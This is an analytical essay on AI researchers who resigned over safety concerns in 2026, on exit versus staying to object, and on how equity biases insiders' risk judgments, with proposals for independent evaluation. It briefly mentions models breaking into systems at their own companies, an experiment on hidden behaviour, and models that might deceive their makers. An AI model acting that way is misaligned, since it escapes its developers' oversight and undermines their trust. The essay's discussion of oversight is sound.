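Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after spending three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data and gains most of its abilities. Two months later, he said he was not sure he had been right to leave. His doubt is reasonable, because someone who resigns stops contributing to the company's work but also loses whatever influence he had over it.

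### Coxon's resignation

Coxon knew about the risks of AI before he worked in the field. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he came across the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the subject, *Superintelligence*, while at school in Oxford. He joined OpenAI in 2023 through a programme for researchers new to the field. A friend tried to talk him out of working on pretraining, arguing that it could be dangerous for the world, but he continued. He assumed that governments would agree to slow AI down if that became necessary.

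In 2026 Jacob Coxon moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*. A week before he resigned, he switched from training models to researching how to make them safer. He had been at the company for about four months.

Most reports date his resignation to Tuesday 8 September, but Nolan dates it to the Monday. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, dates it to the evening of the 8th in California, which was already the 9th in Europe.

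Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of acting irresponsibly. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the danger and raced anyway. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* translates the whole thread into Turkish, including its more hopeful part. Coxon thought that warnings such as the Hugging Face attack had made it easier for American companies to agree on a slower pace. But he did not think the world was on course to avoid a global race, and he said that avoiding one might take a temporary ban on making models more capable. A Fortune columnist complained that he never told people what to do about the danger. That is fair with regard to ordinary readers, but he did say what companies and governments should do.

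He did not accuse Anthropic of breaking its own safety rules. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that it would. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he said. He also rejects the label "whistleblower", because he revealed no company secrets and only said in public what researchers say in private. His evidence was therefore mostly his colleagues' beliefs, which they were best placed to confirm or deny.

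He ended by asking researchers at the AI companies whether they wanted to start training a superintelligence without a rigorous understanding of its mind. He also asked whether the right response was to "put your head down because 'it's happening anyway'" or to call for different conditions. He did not ask anyone to resign, though Nolan describes this as a call to follow his lead. An employee could answer the appeal by staying and objecting.

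### His doubts in November

On 9 November Coxon discussed his decision with the political scientist Rob Reich at Stanford University. NDTV reports that he had "not been convinced" he was achieving more outside Anthropic than he would have by staying and doing safety research, and that he did not rule out going back. *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown* (Grayson, 2026) reports that he felt he was still "shouting into the wind".

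By then he had a more definite proposal for an international body that would monitor AI chips and ensure that no more than 5% of their computing power went into training new models. He thought national political organising would achieve more than protests aimed at companies.

Ten days later he stood among protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. He told AFP that he would ideally like to do safety research but that "there's not enough time for that", and that only political action would slow the companies down (*'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants*, The Standard). If he is right that there is too little time, the research he gave up was worth less than he had suggested at Stanford. But he could also have made the political case without resigning, since Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks had criticised the industry in public and kept their jobs.

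### Others who left

Bilal Chughtai, who worked on safety and alignment at Google DeepMind in London, resigned within days of Dario Amodei's call in September to slow the pace of AI. In a post quoted in Hindustan Times' *Google researcher says AI may 'kill us all' in exit post*, he said that AI might kill everyone and that the companies were not on track to solve alignment in time. He was still optimistic that people could handle AI safely if the companies coordinated instead of racing.

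Chughtai's departure is harder to justify by its direct effects than Coxon's would have been a few weeks earlier. A pretraining researcher who leaves stops making models more capable, but Chughtai gave up work meant to make them safe. That work was badly needed if alignment is falling behind, as he believes. He could reply that safety research does little good at a company that will not slow down to use it, or that his warning was worth more than his research.

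Several people have left AI companies with worries about safety. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and soon joined Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI that spring and started a group that forecasts how AI will develop. Mrinank Sharma issued a public warning when he left Anthropic in February 2026.

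None of them reached nearly as many people as Coxon. According to paddo, Coxon's first post had 169 million views after five days, against 6 million for Leike's and about 1 million for Sharma's. paddo attributes this to senior people still at the companies publicly agreeing with Coxon, which made his claim closer to a disclosure. That is plausible, though Hindustan Times also points to the alarming events of the preceding months. Critics of Coxon saw a coordinated campaign, but coordination would not make his message any less true. He says that he decided to leave on his own and then took advice from friends and people in AI safety, some of whom helped to spread his message.

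Coxon was surprised by the response, so it cannot have made his decision right. When he resigned, he could reasonably have expected an audience like Leike's. If paddo is right, Coxon's warning spread as widely as it did because other people who shared his fears had not resigned.

### Saunders' principles

William Saunders resigned from OpenAI after three years on its alignment teams. In 2024 he published *Principles for the AGI race*, a set of rules for people in his position. In it, he imagines himself as a 1940s physicist who joins the Manhattan Project to stop Hitler. He hopes he would have left the project, as Joseph Rotblat did, or at least signed Leo Szilard's petition, and he asks what could have kept him on the right path if he had been biased, badly informed or deliberately misled.

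Saunders does not think it would have been enough to work out the consequences of each decision as it came up, because there were plausible arguments of that kind for joining the Manhattan Project and for bombing Japan. Someone weighing consequences may have false beliefs about the world, and the people around him may have biased his judgment. Saunders therefore prefers rules that would limit the damage even if the person following them turned out to be wrong. Philosophers call this rule consequentialism, the view that people should follow the rules that would have the best results if everyone in a similar position adopted them.

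His rules say that people making a decision that could lead to disaster should seek the broadest legitimate authority they can. He objects that the Manhattan Project kept Congress mostly in the dark, and he would ideally consult the public and other countries too. Secrecy is not always a good excuse for not consulting them, because officials can ask about hypothetical cases in advance without revealing what they are building. At the very least, some of the people deciding should have no stake in the result.

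They should also have overwhelming evidence that the benefits exceed the risks, and independent reviewers should check it. Saunders ranks possible evidence from mathematical proof down to "vibes". If developers patch one dangerous behaviour in a system without understanding its cause, he would not accept the patch as evidence of safety, since nobody would know how many similar faults remained.

Saunders also wants the benefits to exceed the risks by a wide margin. Benefits 1.1 times as large as the risks would not be enough, he writes, but ten times might be, provided the people deciding were confident that they had not made a tenfold error. The founder in the invented example reduces the risk from her rivals by 7 points and adds 5 of her own, a ratio of 1.4. To reach a ratio of ten, she would have to remove 50 points, but her rivals create only 20. Even if she eliminated all of their risk,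 she could add no more than 2 points herself. On risk reduction alone she falls far short, though Saunders would also let her count scientific and economic benefits.

Saunders's other rules are about races. He defines racing as doing something that would otherwise be bad for other people, on the ground that it is better to win than to let a rival win. This counts as racing even if the rival takes no notice. Under his rules, people should write down what would make them stop, and how they would do it, before they join a race. He thinks an AI company could stop without halting all its work. Its staff could make existing models more reliable instead of building more capable ones.

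Anyone racing a rival should also keep checking how far ahead or behind the rival is. A company may conclude that it has to go faster because a competitor is close behind, when the competitor has kept up only by copying and might never overtake it. Anyone who cites China as a reason to race should follow what China is building rather than guess at what it could build.

Saunders wants those racing to build a dangerous technology to seriously try alternatives, starting with negotiation, because it takes few resources and can't succeed unless someone tries it. He also suggests attracting the rival's scientists. The United States drew in many of the physicists who could have built a bomb elsewhere, and he wonders whether it could have stopped at that, without building a bomb itself.

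The last rule is for people who notice that they cannot follow the other rules. Warning signs include being shut out of important information, seeing bad decisions go uncorrected and having no way to hold leaders to account. Saunders admits it is hard to know what to do then, but he thinks leaving is the safest default.

### Whether rules do better

The utilitarian philosopher J. J. C. Smart called it "rule worship" to follow a rule when breaking it would clearly do more good. The objection is strong when the person can see that breaking the rule would be better. Saunders is writing for people who think they can see this but may be mistaken, and for them he has a good case. A researcher might write in January that she will leave if her company stops letting outsiders test its models. If it stops in June, what she wrote will make it harder for her to explain the change away.

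Some of the rules don't constrain people much. Someone has to decide whether evidence is overwhelming or whether an attempt to negotiate was serious, and it may be the same biased person Saunders is worried about. So the rules that depend on something other people can check, such as a written exit condition or an independent review, are more useful.

Saunders also says he fears the harm from acting more than the harm from holding back, because some failures are irreversible. A builder would answer that a disaster caused by her rivals would be irreversible too. That answer justifies acting only if she has good evidence that her taking part would prevent such a disaster, and under his rules she must find out whether it would.

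The rule about leaving does less well on Saunders' own test, which asks what would happen if everyone in the same position followed it. The company might have to change course if enough people left, but if only the most worried left, those who remained would be less likely to object to the next bad decision. Something like this happened at OpenAI, where Saunders writes that many, perhaps all, of the colleagues who had joined him in arguing against releasing the most dangerous class of model later left.

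### Leaving quietly, leaving publicly and staying to object

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that complaints from members of a failing organisation carry more weight when those members could leave. But if leaving is too easy, the members most likely to complain go first. He also argued that the more harm an organisation does to the public, the more its members feel they have to stay to prevent something worse. An AI researcher could keep reasoning this way until a disaster happens, because each more dangerous model would seem to make her presence more necessary.

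Saunders had planned to leave mostly quietly, to avoid making trouble for colleagues who thought it worth staying. Someone who leaves quietly stops adding to the danger, and this is the kindest way to treat friends in the company. But the public learns nothing, and the company loses only what the person did better than their replacement. Joe Benton's exit fell between a quiet departure and a public protest. He left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and only later wrote publicly that humanity might not survive the race.

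Employees may also not choose to leave quietly. OpenAI used to ask departing staff to sign agreements under which they could lose shares worth millions of dollars if they criticised the company. It kept these agreements secret from remaining staff. Saunders, who lost his remaining trust in the company because of the agreements, pointed out that OpenAI could have fired someone who objected to a dangerous release and then used such an agreement to keep that person from telling the government.

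An employee who resigns publicly in protest also warns others, and people have more reason to believe a warning from someone who gave up a good job to make it. But the employee can do this only once, and afterwards has to rely on former colleagues to learn what the company is doing. If the employee worked on safety, the job may go to someone less willing to object.

Employees who stay can object together. In July 2026, more than 1,100 staff of the leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". By September it had more than 1,300 signatories, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Nolan. The letter called for tools that would make it possible to deliberately slow automated AI development. No company could quickly replace so many people, and the signatories kept their jobs and their knowledge of what was happening inside. But they went on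 building while they waited for an answer, and a company can praise a letter without acting on it.

Coxon thinks this is mostly what happens. At Stanford he said that the companies pay "lip service" to slowing down so that their employees do not leave en masse. If he is right, the threat of resignations has so far changed only what the companies say. The threat may also be weak. Anthropic's share-sale documents put its "regrettable attrition" at 1% over the year to September, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic's "Weird" Billionaire Boss Once Had A Plan To Pacify The Masses* (2026). The term usually means the loss of people a company wanted to keep. The figure shows that few such people were leaving before Coxon did, but not whether others followed him later, because the year ended about three weeks after he left.

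Employees could make their threat to quit more credible by pledging to resign together if their company crossed a stated line, such as training a self-improving system without outside approval. The pledge might take effect only once 500 people had signed, so that nobody gave up a job without changing anything. The company would know in advance how many employees it stood to lose. It might still cross the line, and would then lose its most careful staff when it most needed them. The line should therefore mark a point beyond which those people could do little good by staying.

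Whether an employee should resign or stay depends partly on her job. A pretraining researcher who believes that her company raises the total risk has little reason to stay, but a safety researcher who can delay a release has good reason to stay as long as managers listen to her.

### Whether protest changed the companies

The clearest case of staff changing a company's policy happened before most of the resignations. The first draft of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a policy for measuring dangerous abilities in its models, did not specify whether the company would release a model rated "Critical", such as one that could break into any software or do AI research entirely by itself. A senior executive asked Saunders, then an employee, whether he couldn't imagine wanting to release one. Saunders and several others objected, and OpenAI promised not to release models rated High or Critical unless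 it could reduce the risk. This is Saunders' own account, but he had no obvious reason to flatter a company he had left in anger. The chief executive still had the main say in whether a model was safe enough, and could overrule his advisory group.

Resignations probably helped end OpenAI's secret exit agreements. The company began to withdraw them only after they became public and it came under pressure from inside and outside. The people who had left were the ones who had seen the agreements, so employees could not have achieved this by staying. Ending the agreements made it easier for employees to speak after they left, though it did not make the models any safer.

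The evidence from 2026 is harder to interpret. Nolan says OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training partly because of the employees' concerns, but both companies were also investigating break-ins by their own models. On 28 August OpenAI started training a model it described as significantly more powerful than its best public one.

Within days of Coxon's resignation, the heads of several AI companies agreed that the industry should slow down, and Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. The resignation may not have caused this, despite the timing. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already called for a slower pace the Sunday before, and the reasons Amodei gave in his essay would have held even if Coxon had stayed. paddo points out that Coxon and Amodei agreed much more about the danger than about the remedy. Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban on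 improving models, while Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training.

By late November OpenAI had taken some modest steps. *AI #195*, by the blogger Zvi, mentions its new "somewhat embedded" outside evaluators, and *AI #196*, also by Zvi, reports that the company proposed a measure of pretraining progress that companies could use to pace themselves. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released new models that month. Coxon may have helped to make the subject respectable in public, which could matter later if governments act. There is no good evidence that his resignation or Chughtai's made any company train its models more slowly.

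### Responsibility for work already done

A model does not become less capable when one of its makers resigns. Any risk an engineer helped create remains after he leaves, and the company can use his methods in its next system. Coxon worked on GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's most widely used models, and his later resignation from another company did not change the model.

Under section 2.06 of the Model Penal Code, someone who has helped with a planned crime can escape liability as an accomplice if he ends his part before it happens and either makes his help useless, warns the police in time or otherwise makes a proper effort to prevent the crime. Building AI is not a crime, but the rule is a sensible guide to what a person owes after contributing to a danger. A researcher cannot take back what he taught a company, so by this standard resigning quietly is not enough on its own, and he also has to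 warn people or try to prevent the harm in some other way. Coxon's public warning and his campaign for limits therefore count in his favour.

A proper effort would reduce Coxon's responsibility for what the company does next, particularly if he opposed it, but he would still have helped to impose the earlier risk. How much blame he deserves for that depends on what he believed at the time. He had heard from a friend that pretraining might be dangerous, but carried on because he expected governments to step in. That was a reason, but he could have checked whether any government was preparing to do so.

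People who resign can also use their skills to scrutinize AI companies from outside. Saunders planned to help governments and independent groups build their own expertise, because if every capable researcher works for an AI company, nobody else can tell whether the companies' safety claims are true. For the same reason, he asked people who had not yet joined a company to consider the alternatives first.

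## Money, status and insiders' judgment of the risk

The people who know most about how much risk an AI company removes from others (*r*) and how much it adds (*s*) often own shares in it. This conflict of interest can bias their judgment even when they are honest. An employee who sincerely wants to prevent a disaster may still find it easy to believe that her employer makes one less likely.

A small bias can lead a founder to think her company lowers risk when it raises it. Suppose the company removes 5.5 points of risk and adds 6, raising the total by half a point. If she overestimates the first figure by 15% and underestimates the second by 15%, she will put them at about 6.3 and 5.1 and conclude that the company lowers the total by more than a point.

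### What insiders own

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising a record $81.3 billion. That price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, counting the shares it still owes to staff and others. Four days after the listing, the shares closed at $87.64.

OpenAI has not gone public, and Sam Altman said in September that it would not rush to, according to Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*. By 1 December it was aiming to list in the first half of 2027 and struggling to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), a Brazilian report that draws on the Financial Times. In September it had hoped to raise $30 billion at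 a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion.

AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, or in options to buy shares at a fixed price. These vest (become the employee's own) only after she has worked there for a set time. Anthropic's outstanding options were worth $98.2 billion on paper at the end of June, about half of it vested, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. On average, holders could buy a share for $2.89. At that price, an employee with 100,000 options would have been about $8.5 million ahead on 23 November. If she had then persuaded her managers to delay a release, and the shares had fallen by 10%, she would have lost about $880,000. Each of the seven co-founders holds about 240 million shares, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (2026), so the same fall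 would have cost each of them about $2.1 billion.

Few of these people can sell much of their stock yet. *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (The Tech Portal, 2026) reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading, but most existing holders must wait up to 180 days to sell the rest, and the co-founders up to 365. An employee who decides now that her shares are biasing her judgment may have to keep most of them until the spring.

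Anthropic itself also has a financial stake. It has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about $33 billion. A slowdown could make those bills very hard to pay, even if every employee gave away their shares.

### Three people and their shares

Anthropic employees have to stay for six months before any shares vest, and Jacob Coxon left after four. He told Mills (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026) that he had nothing left to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years and presumably kept their stock.

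Coxon kept the shares he had earned at OpenAI. NDTV reports that when Rob Reich asked him about them at Stanford, Coxon agreed that they were "blood money" and said that he liked money. He said he would donate the proceeds if he thought it would change anything. He has not said how much the shares are worth.

Coxon's OpenAI shares are a poor reason to distrust his warning, because they would probably lose value if governments limited the whole industry, as he wants. A stronger objection is that if the money really is blood money, as he calls it, he is profiting from what he considers a wrong, whether or not it affects his judgment. His excuse that donating it would change nothing also resembles the excuse that somebody else would do the work. A donation might not slow OpenAI, but it would help whoever received it.

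Joe Carlsmith's shares bear more directly on his judgment because he still works at Anthropic. When he announced the job in 2025, a reader objected that he would stand to lose a lot of money if he concluded that further training was unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that this was a real conflict, and that it was worst for the company's leaders, who have the most shares and the most influence. He said that shares might distort what an employee believes about the risk, or that she might see the risk clearly and still prefer what was best for shareholders.

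He decided to accept the shares for the time being anyway. He wanted to be able to donate a lot of money, but he also cited his own security, the freedom to change careers, help for his family and perhaps having children. He acknowledged that some of these reasons were not altruistic. He promised to keep thinking about it and to give up the shares if he came to believe he should, and he planned to live so that he could leave the company comfortably.

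Carlsmith is unusually frank, but his plan has a flaw. He will still own the shares when he decides whether to give them up, and waiting makes giving them up more expensive. In April 2026 Anthropic arranged for shareholders, including some staff, to sell at about $25.91 a share. By late November, shares were trading at more than three times that price.

One of Carlsmith's colleagues said in the discussion that owning shares hardly affected his decisions. He could not remember ever thinking about his own holdings when he argued inside Anthropic for something that would cost it money. He suspected that other pressures biased him much more, including his friends, a secure, high-status job, a fear of hurting people's feelings and the pleasure of having inside knowledge. Another reader replied that people don't notice everything that influences them, so not having thought about the money proves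 little. The colleague accepted that outsiders had no reason to take his word for it.

Pressures other than money probably also affect insiders' judgment of the risk. C. S. Lewis warned students in a 1944 lecture, "The Inner Ring", that the wish to belong to a circle of insiders can lead people who are not yet bad to do very bad things. Nobody at Los Alamos had a financial stake in the bomb, but Rotblat's colleagues feared for their careers. Saunders goes further and argues that people who have spent years building something and making it safe can't be trusted to think critically about its dangers. If he is right, a safety researcher who owns no shares still has a motive to believe that her work succeeded.

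Coxon noticed another pressure, telling Mills that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which can help people justify pushing ahead. Colleagues who share a low opinion of their rivals will tend to overestimate *r*, and no one they work with has much reason to correct them.

### Shares as a price for silence

A company can also use shares to stop people from saying what they believe. OpenAI did this until 2024 with secret exit agreements that banned criticism of the company. Departing staff who did not sign within 60 days could lose shares they had already earned.

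Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left that spring. He said the shares he stood to lose were worth about $1.7 million, or about 85% of his family's wealth. The news site Vox exposed the agreements in May. OpenAI then said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares and never would. It released most former employees from the ban on criticism, and Kokotajlo kept his shares.

His refusal is good evidence that he meant what he said, since he was prepared to give up a lot of money to be free to say it. The agreements also make it harder to interpret the silence of other people who left, who may have had no complaints or may have kept quiet because they needed the money.

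Some of Anthropic's severance agreements also banned criticism, and the company said in July 2024 that people who had signed them were free to raise safety concerns. Offering a departing employee extra money for her silence is less coercive than threatening to take what she has already earned, but both keep the same information from the public.

### Evidence that stakes bend sincere judgment

The economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein, with colleagues, tested whether people's interests affect what they honestly believe. They gave pairs of students the file of a real lawsuit by an injured motorcyclist against a driver for $100,000. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and they tried to agree on a settlement. Before negotiating, each student privately guessed the judge's award, and the researchers paid a bonus for close guesses.

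When the students knew their roles before reading the file, the motorcyclists' guesses averaged about $18,500 higher than the drivers', and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their roles only after reading it, the gap was about $6,900, and 6% of pairs failed to settle. Both groups had the same facts and the same reason to be accurate. The bias seems to have arisen mostly while they were reading, because students who knew their side gave more weight to whatever helped it.

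AI staff are in a similar position, since the evidence about AI risk is ambiguous and they read it while working for one side. They also have far more at stake than the students, who were playing for a few dollars. But the students were bargaining against an opponent, which encourages people to take sides, and they had only just learned about the case. Someone who studied AI risk for years before joining a company is more like a student who learned his role late. Carlsmith published most of what he thinks about AI before he joined Anthropic, so readers can at least see whether his views change.

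Auditors are supposed to check a company's accounts impartially, although the company pays them. In a 2010 study by Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman, participants played the buyer or seller of a fictional company, or an auditor working for one of them, and estimated the company's value. The auditors' valuations favoured their own clients. When the researchers then asked for private estimates and paid for accuracy, the auditors remained biased in the same direction, which suggests that they believed their valuations.

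Professionals show this bias too. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore reported in 2002 that they gave 139 working auditors five ambiguous cases and asked half the auditors to imagine that the company in question had hired them. Those auditors were on average 30% more likely to approve its accounts. No real client or fee was involved, so imagining whose side they were on was enough to influence them. This supports Carlsmith's colleague, who thought that belonging to Anthropic affected him more than his shares did. The study applies best to staff who test whether their own company's models are safe to release, because they too use imprecise standards to judge doubtful cases.

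Medical research offers evidence from real decisions. A 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, compared studies of drugs and medical devices sponsored by manufacturers with studies that were not. The sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Yet they were no worse on most standard measures of quality, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments, and were better at keeping patients and doctors unaware of who got which treatment.

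Part of the gap may be innocent, since companies may pay mainly for trials of drugs that they have good reason to think will work. But a sponsor can also bias the results by comparing its drug with a weak rival or by publishing only the trials that go well. AI companies likewise choose which dangers to test for, when to stop testing and what to publish, so even honest experiments could make their models look safer than they are. They have more freedom in these choices than drug companies, because AI has no agreed tests as strict as a clinical trial. But they sometimes publish alarming results, such as those of Hubinger's experiment on hidden behaviour.

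Having people declare their interests, the obvious response, can make their advice more biased. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, people guessed the value of the coins in a jar they saw only briefly, after hearing a figure from an adviser who had a better look. Advisers paid for the guesser's accuracy suggested about $16.50 on average. Those who earned more if the guess was high suggested about $20 without disclosure, and about $24 when the guesser knew about the conflict.

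Knowing about the conflict made people discount the advice, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration. They guessed less accurately and earned less than people who had not been told. Cain and his colleagues suggested that disclosure made advisers feel free to exaggerate, partly because the people they advised had been warned.

That result suggests that "I own shares in Anthropic" is of limited help to a listener, who does not know how much to adjust for it and may not even know in which direction. It is not a reason for AI staff to hide their shares, because few researchers set out to mislead people as the advisers did, and a disclosure can prompt journalists to look for a second opinion.

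### What a conflict of interest does not prove

A biased person may still be right. If a shareholder says that her company's safety methods have spread to its rivals, others can check this by looking at the methods the rivals use. People who distrust everyone with a stake would also miss what they could learn from most of those who have worked on the most capable models.

Warnings from insiders often run against their interests. An employee who says publicly that AI may kill everyone gives regulators a reason to restrict her company and customers a reason to avoid it, so Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is hard to explain as an attempt to raise the share price. But the risk-reduction argument depends on how much risk one company adds and removes, and an employee who is believable about the total risk may still be biased about her employer's effect on it. If most of the danger comes from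 rivals, a high total even makes a careful company look more necessary.

Critics also have money or reputation at stake, though usually much less than a co-founder does. Yann LeCun, who dismisses the risk of extinction, runs a company whose success depends on a different approach to AI. Organisations that campaign against the danger rely on donors who fear it, and an author whose book predicts disaster would be embarrassed to change his mind.

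Some people think the warnings are marketing. The computer scientist Andrew Ng argued in 2023 that large companies were stoking fear of extinction to win rules that would burden competitors who give their models away. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using "fear-mongering" for the same purpose. A simpler charge is that warning of catastrophe makes a product sound more impressive. One participant in the discussion of Carlsmith's shares said this view was now so common that insiders could no longer gain much public trust by speaking against their own financial interest.

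The charge has some force where companies lobby. Canelakes reports that Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Rules can benefit a large company that has already paid for lawyers and safety teams, and a company can both believe in a rule and profit from it. Backing rules that would cost the company more than they cost its competitors would be a better sign of sincerity.

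Marketing is, however, a poor explanation for why insiders are afraid. Altman wrote in February 2015, before he helped found OpenAI and when he had no AI model to sell, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Coxon had left the company whose product he would have been advertising.

Anthropic's prospectus, the document that describes a company to investors before they buy shares, said that its technology could pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity, according to Newmoney's Greek report *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*. But companies have to disclose serious risks, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that Anthropic mentioned extinction only briefly and tried to sound as much as possible like a normal company. If fear sold shares, Anthropic would also have made it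 central to the prospectus. Mowshowitz, a critic, thought the company played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. His reading suggests that Anthropic says less about the danger when it wants people's money, which is a different worry from Ng's.

### Cash, sales and pledges

An AI company could pay its safety staff entirely in cash, keeping their total pay the same, so that they would lose nothing directly if a warning hurt the share price. Anthropic could probably afford this, since safety staff are only a small part of its workforce and it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal. Carlsmith pointed out that if safety researchers had to give up their shares and got nothing in return, some able people would choose to work on making models more capable instead. Safety staff paid in cash would still depend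 on their salary and on the good opinion of the managers who pay it.

Selling the shares does the same for people who already have them. American law makes it a crime for federal officials to take part in decisions that affect their own finances, and lets officials who have to sell shares to comply put off the tax on their gains. AI companies could start by letting safety staff sell without the usual wait. A seller who bought a broad fund would still own some AI stocks, as Carlsmith did before he joined, but one decision at one company would have much less effect on her wealth.

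About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation scheme, in which the company adds up to three shares for each one an employee pledges. One employee told Carlsmith's readers that he had made a legally binding pledge of half his shares, the most the company would match. The seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, but Anthropic's filing to regulators calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Even if they keep the promise, each would still hold shares worth about $4.2 billion at the 23 November price.

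A binding pledge removes the hope of getting rich but leaves another reason to want a high share price. If an early employee pledges 50,000 shares and the company adds 150,000, a 10% fall from about $87.50 a share costs her chosen charities about $1.75 million. If she thinks the money will save lives, she may care more about that loss than about one of her own. The charities also have a reason to want a high share price. TechCrunch estimated the gifts, excluding the co-founders' pledges, at $156 billion when the shares stood at about $95. By Canelakes's calculation, they were worth $12 billion less at the price two trading days later. If some of the money goes to groups that study or criticise AI companies, those groups will have a reason to hope that Anthropic does well.

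An employee who wants to give the money away without having to keep worrying about the share price could sell her shares and donate the cash, or give the shares to a charity that sells them immediately. Either way, she might lose the company's matching donation.

### Who else should decide

A judge who owns shares in a company that comes before her recuses herself, and another judge takes the case. Recusal works only if someone without a stake is available. At an AI company, almost everyone senior enough to decide whether a model is safe owns shares, so the replacement would have to come from outside.

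Anthropic has part of such an arrangement. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects four of the seven directors, is meant to consist of "financially disinterested trustees". The trustees have no financial reason to prefer an early release, but they choose directors and do not judge individual models. The co-founders control 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters, and Mowshowitz concludes that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. He thinks the trust looks well suited to governing a company but not to overseeing AI safety.

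Outside evaluators could judge the models. Anthropic has promised to let some of them work inside the company, whatever its rivals do. The experiments with auditors suggest that who chooses evaluators and who pays them matters a great deal. An evaluator who needs the company to renew her contract is in much the same position as an auditor who needs to keep a client.

The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues tested a remedy for this in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In an experiment with 473 factories, the researchers randomly assigned auditors to some of them, paid these auditors a fixed fee from a common fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. Over two years, these auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely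 that a factory met the limit. The factories they audited also polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show which mattered most. Measuring smoke is also much easier than judging whether a model might deceive its makers, and a second evaluator could repeat the first one's tests and miss the same danger. But the arrangement would be easy to copy. AI companies could pay into a common fund. A public body could use it to assign evaluators who own no AI shares, rotate them between companies and have others check a sample of their work. Evaluators would also need the right to publish their findings without the company's permission.

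Even good evaluators cannot remove the bias of the people who build the models and decide what to tell the evaluators. To counter self-serving bias, Babcock and her colleagues asked students to list the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%. Telling students about the bias had no effect, because they expected it to affect their opponents and not themselves. Before each major release, an AI company could ask its leaders to write down the strongest argument that the company is making a catastrophe more likely, and give it to the evaluators.
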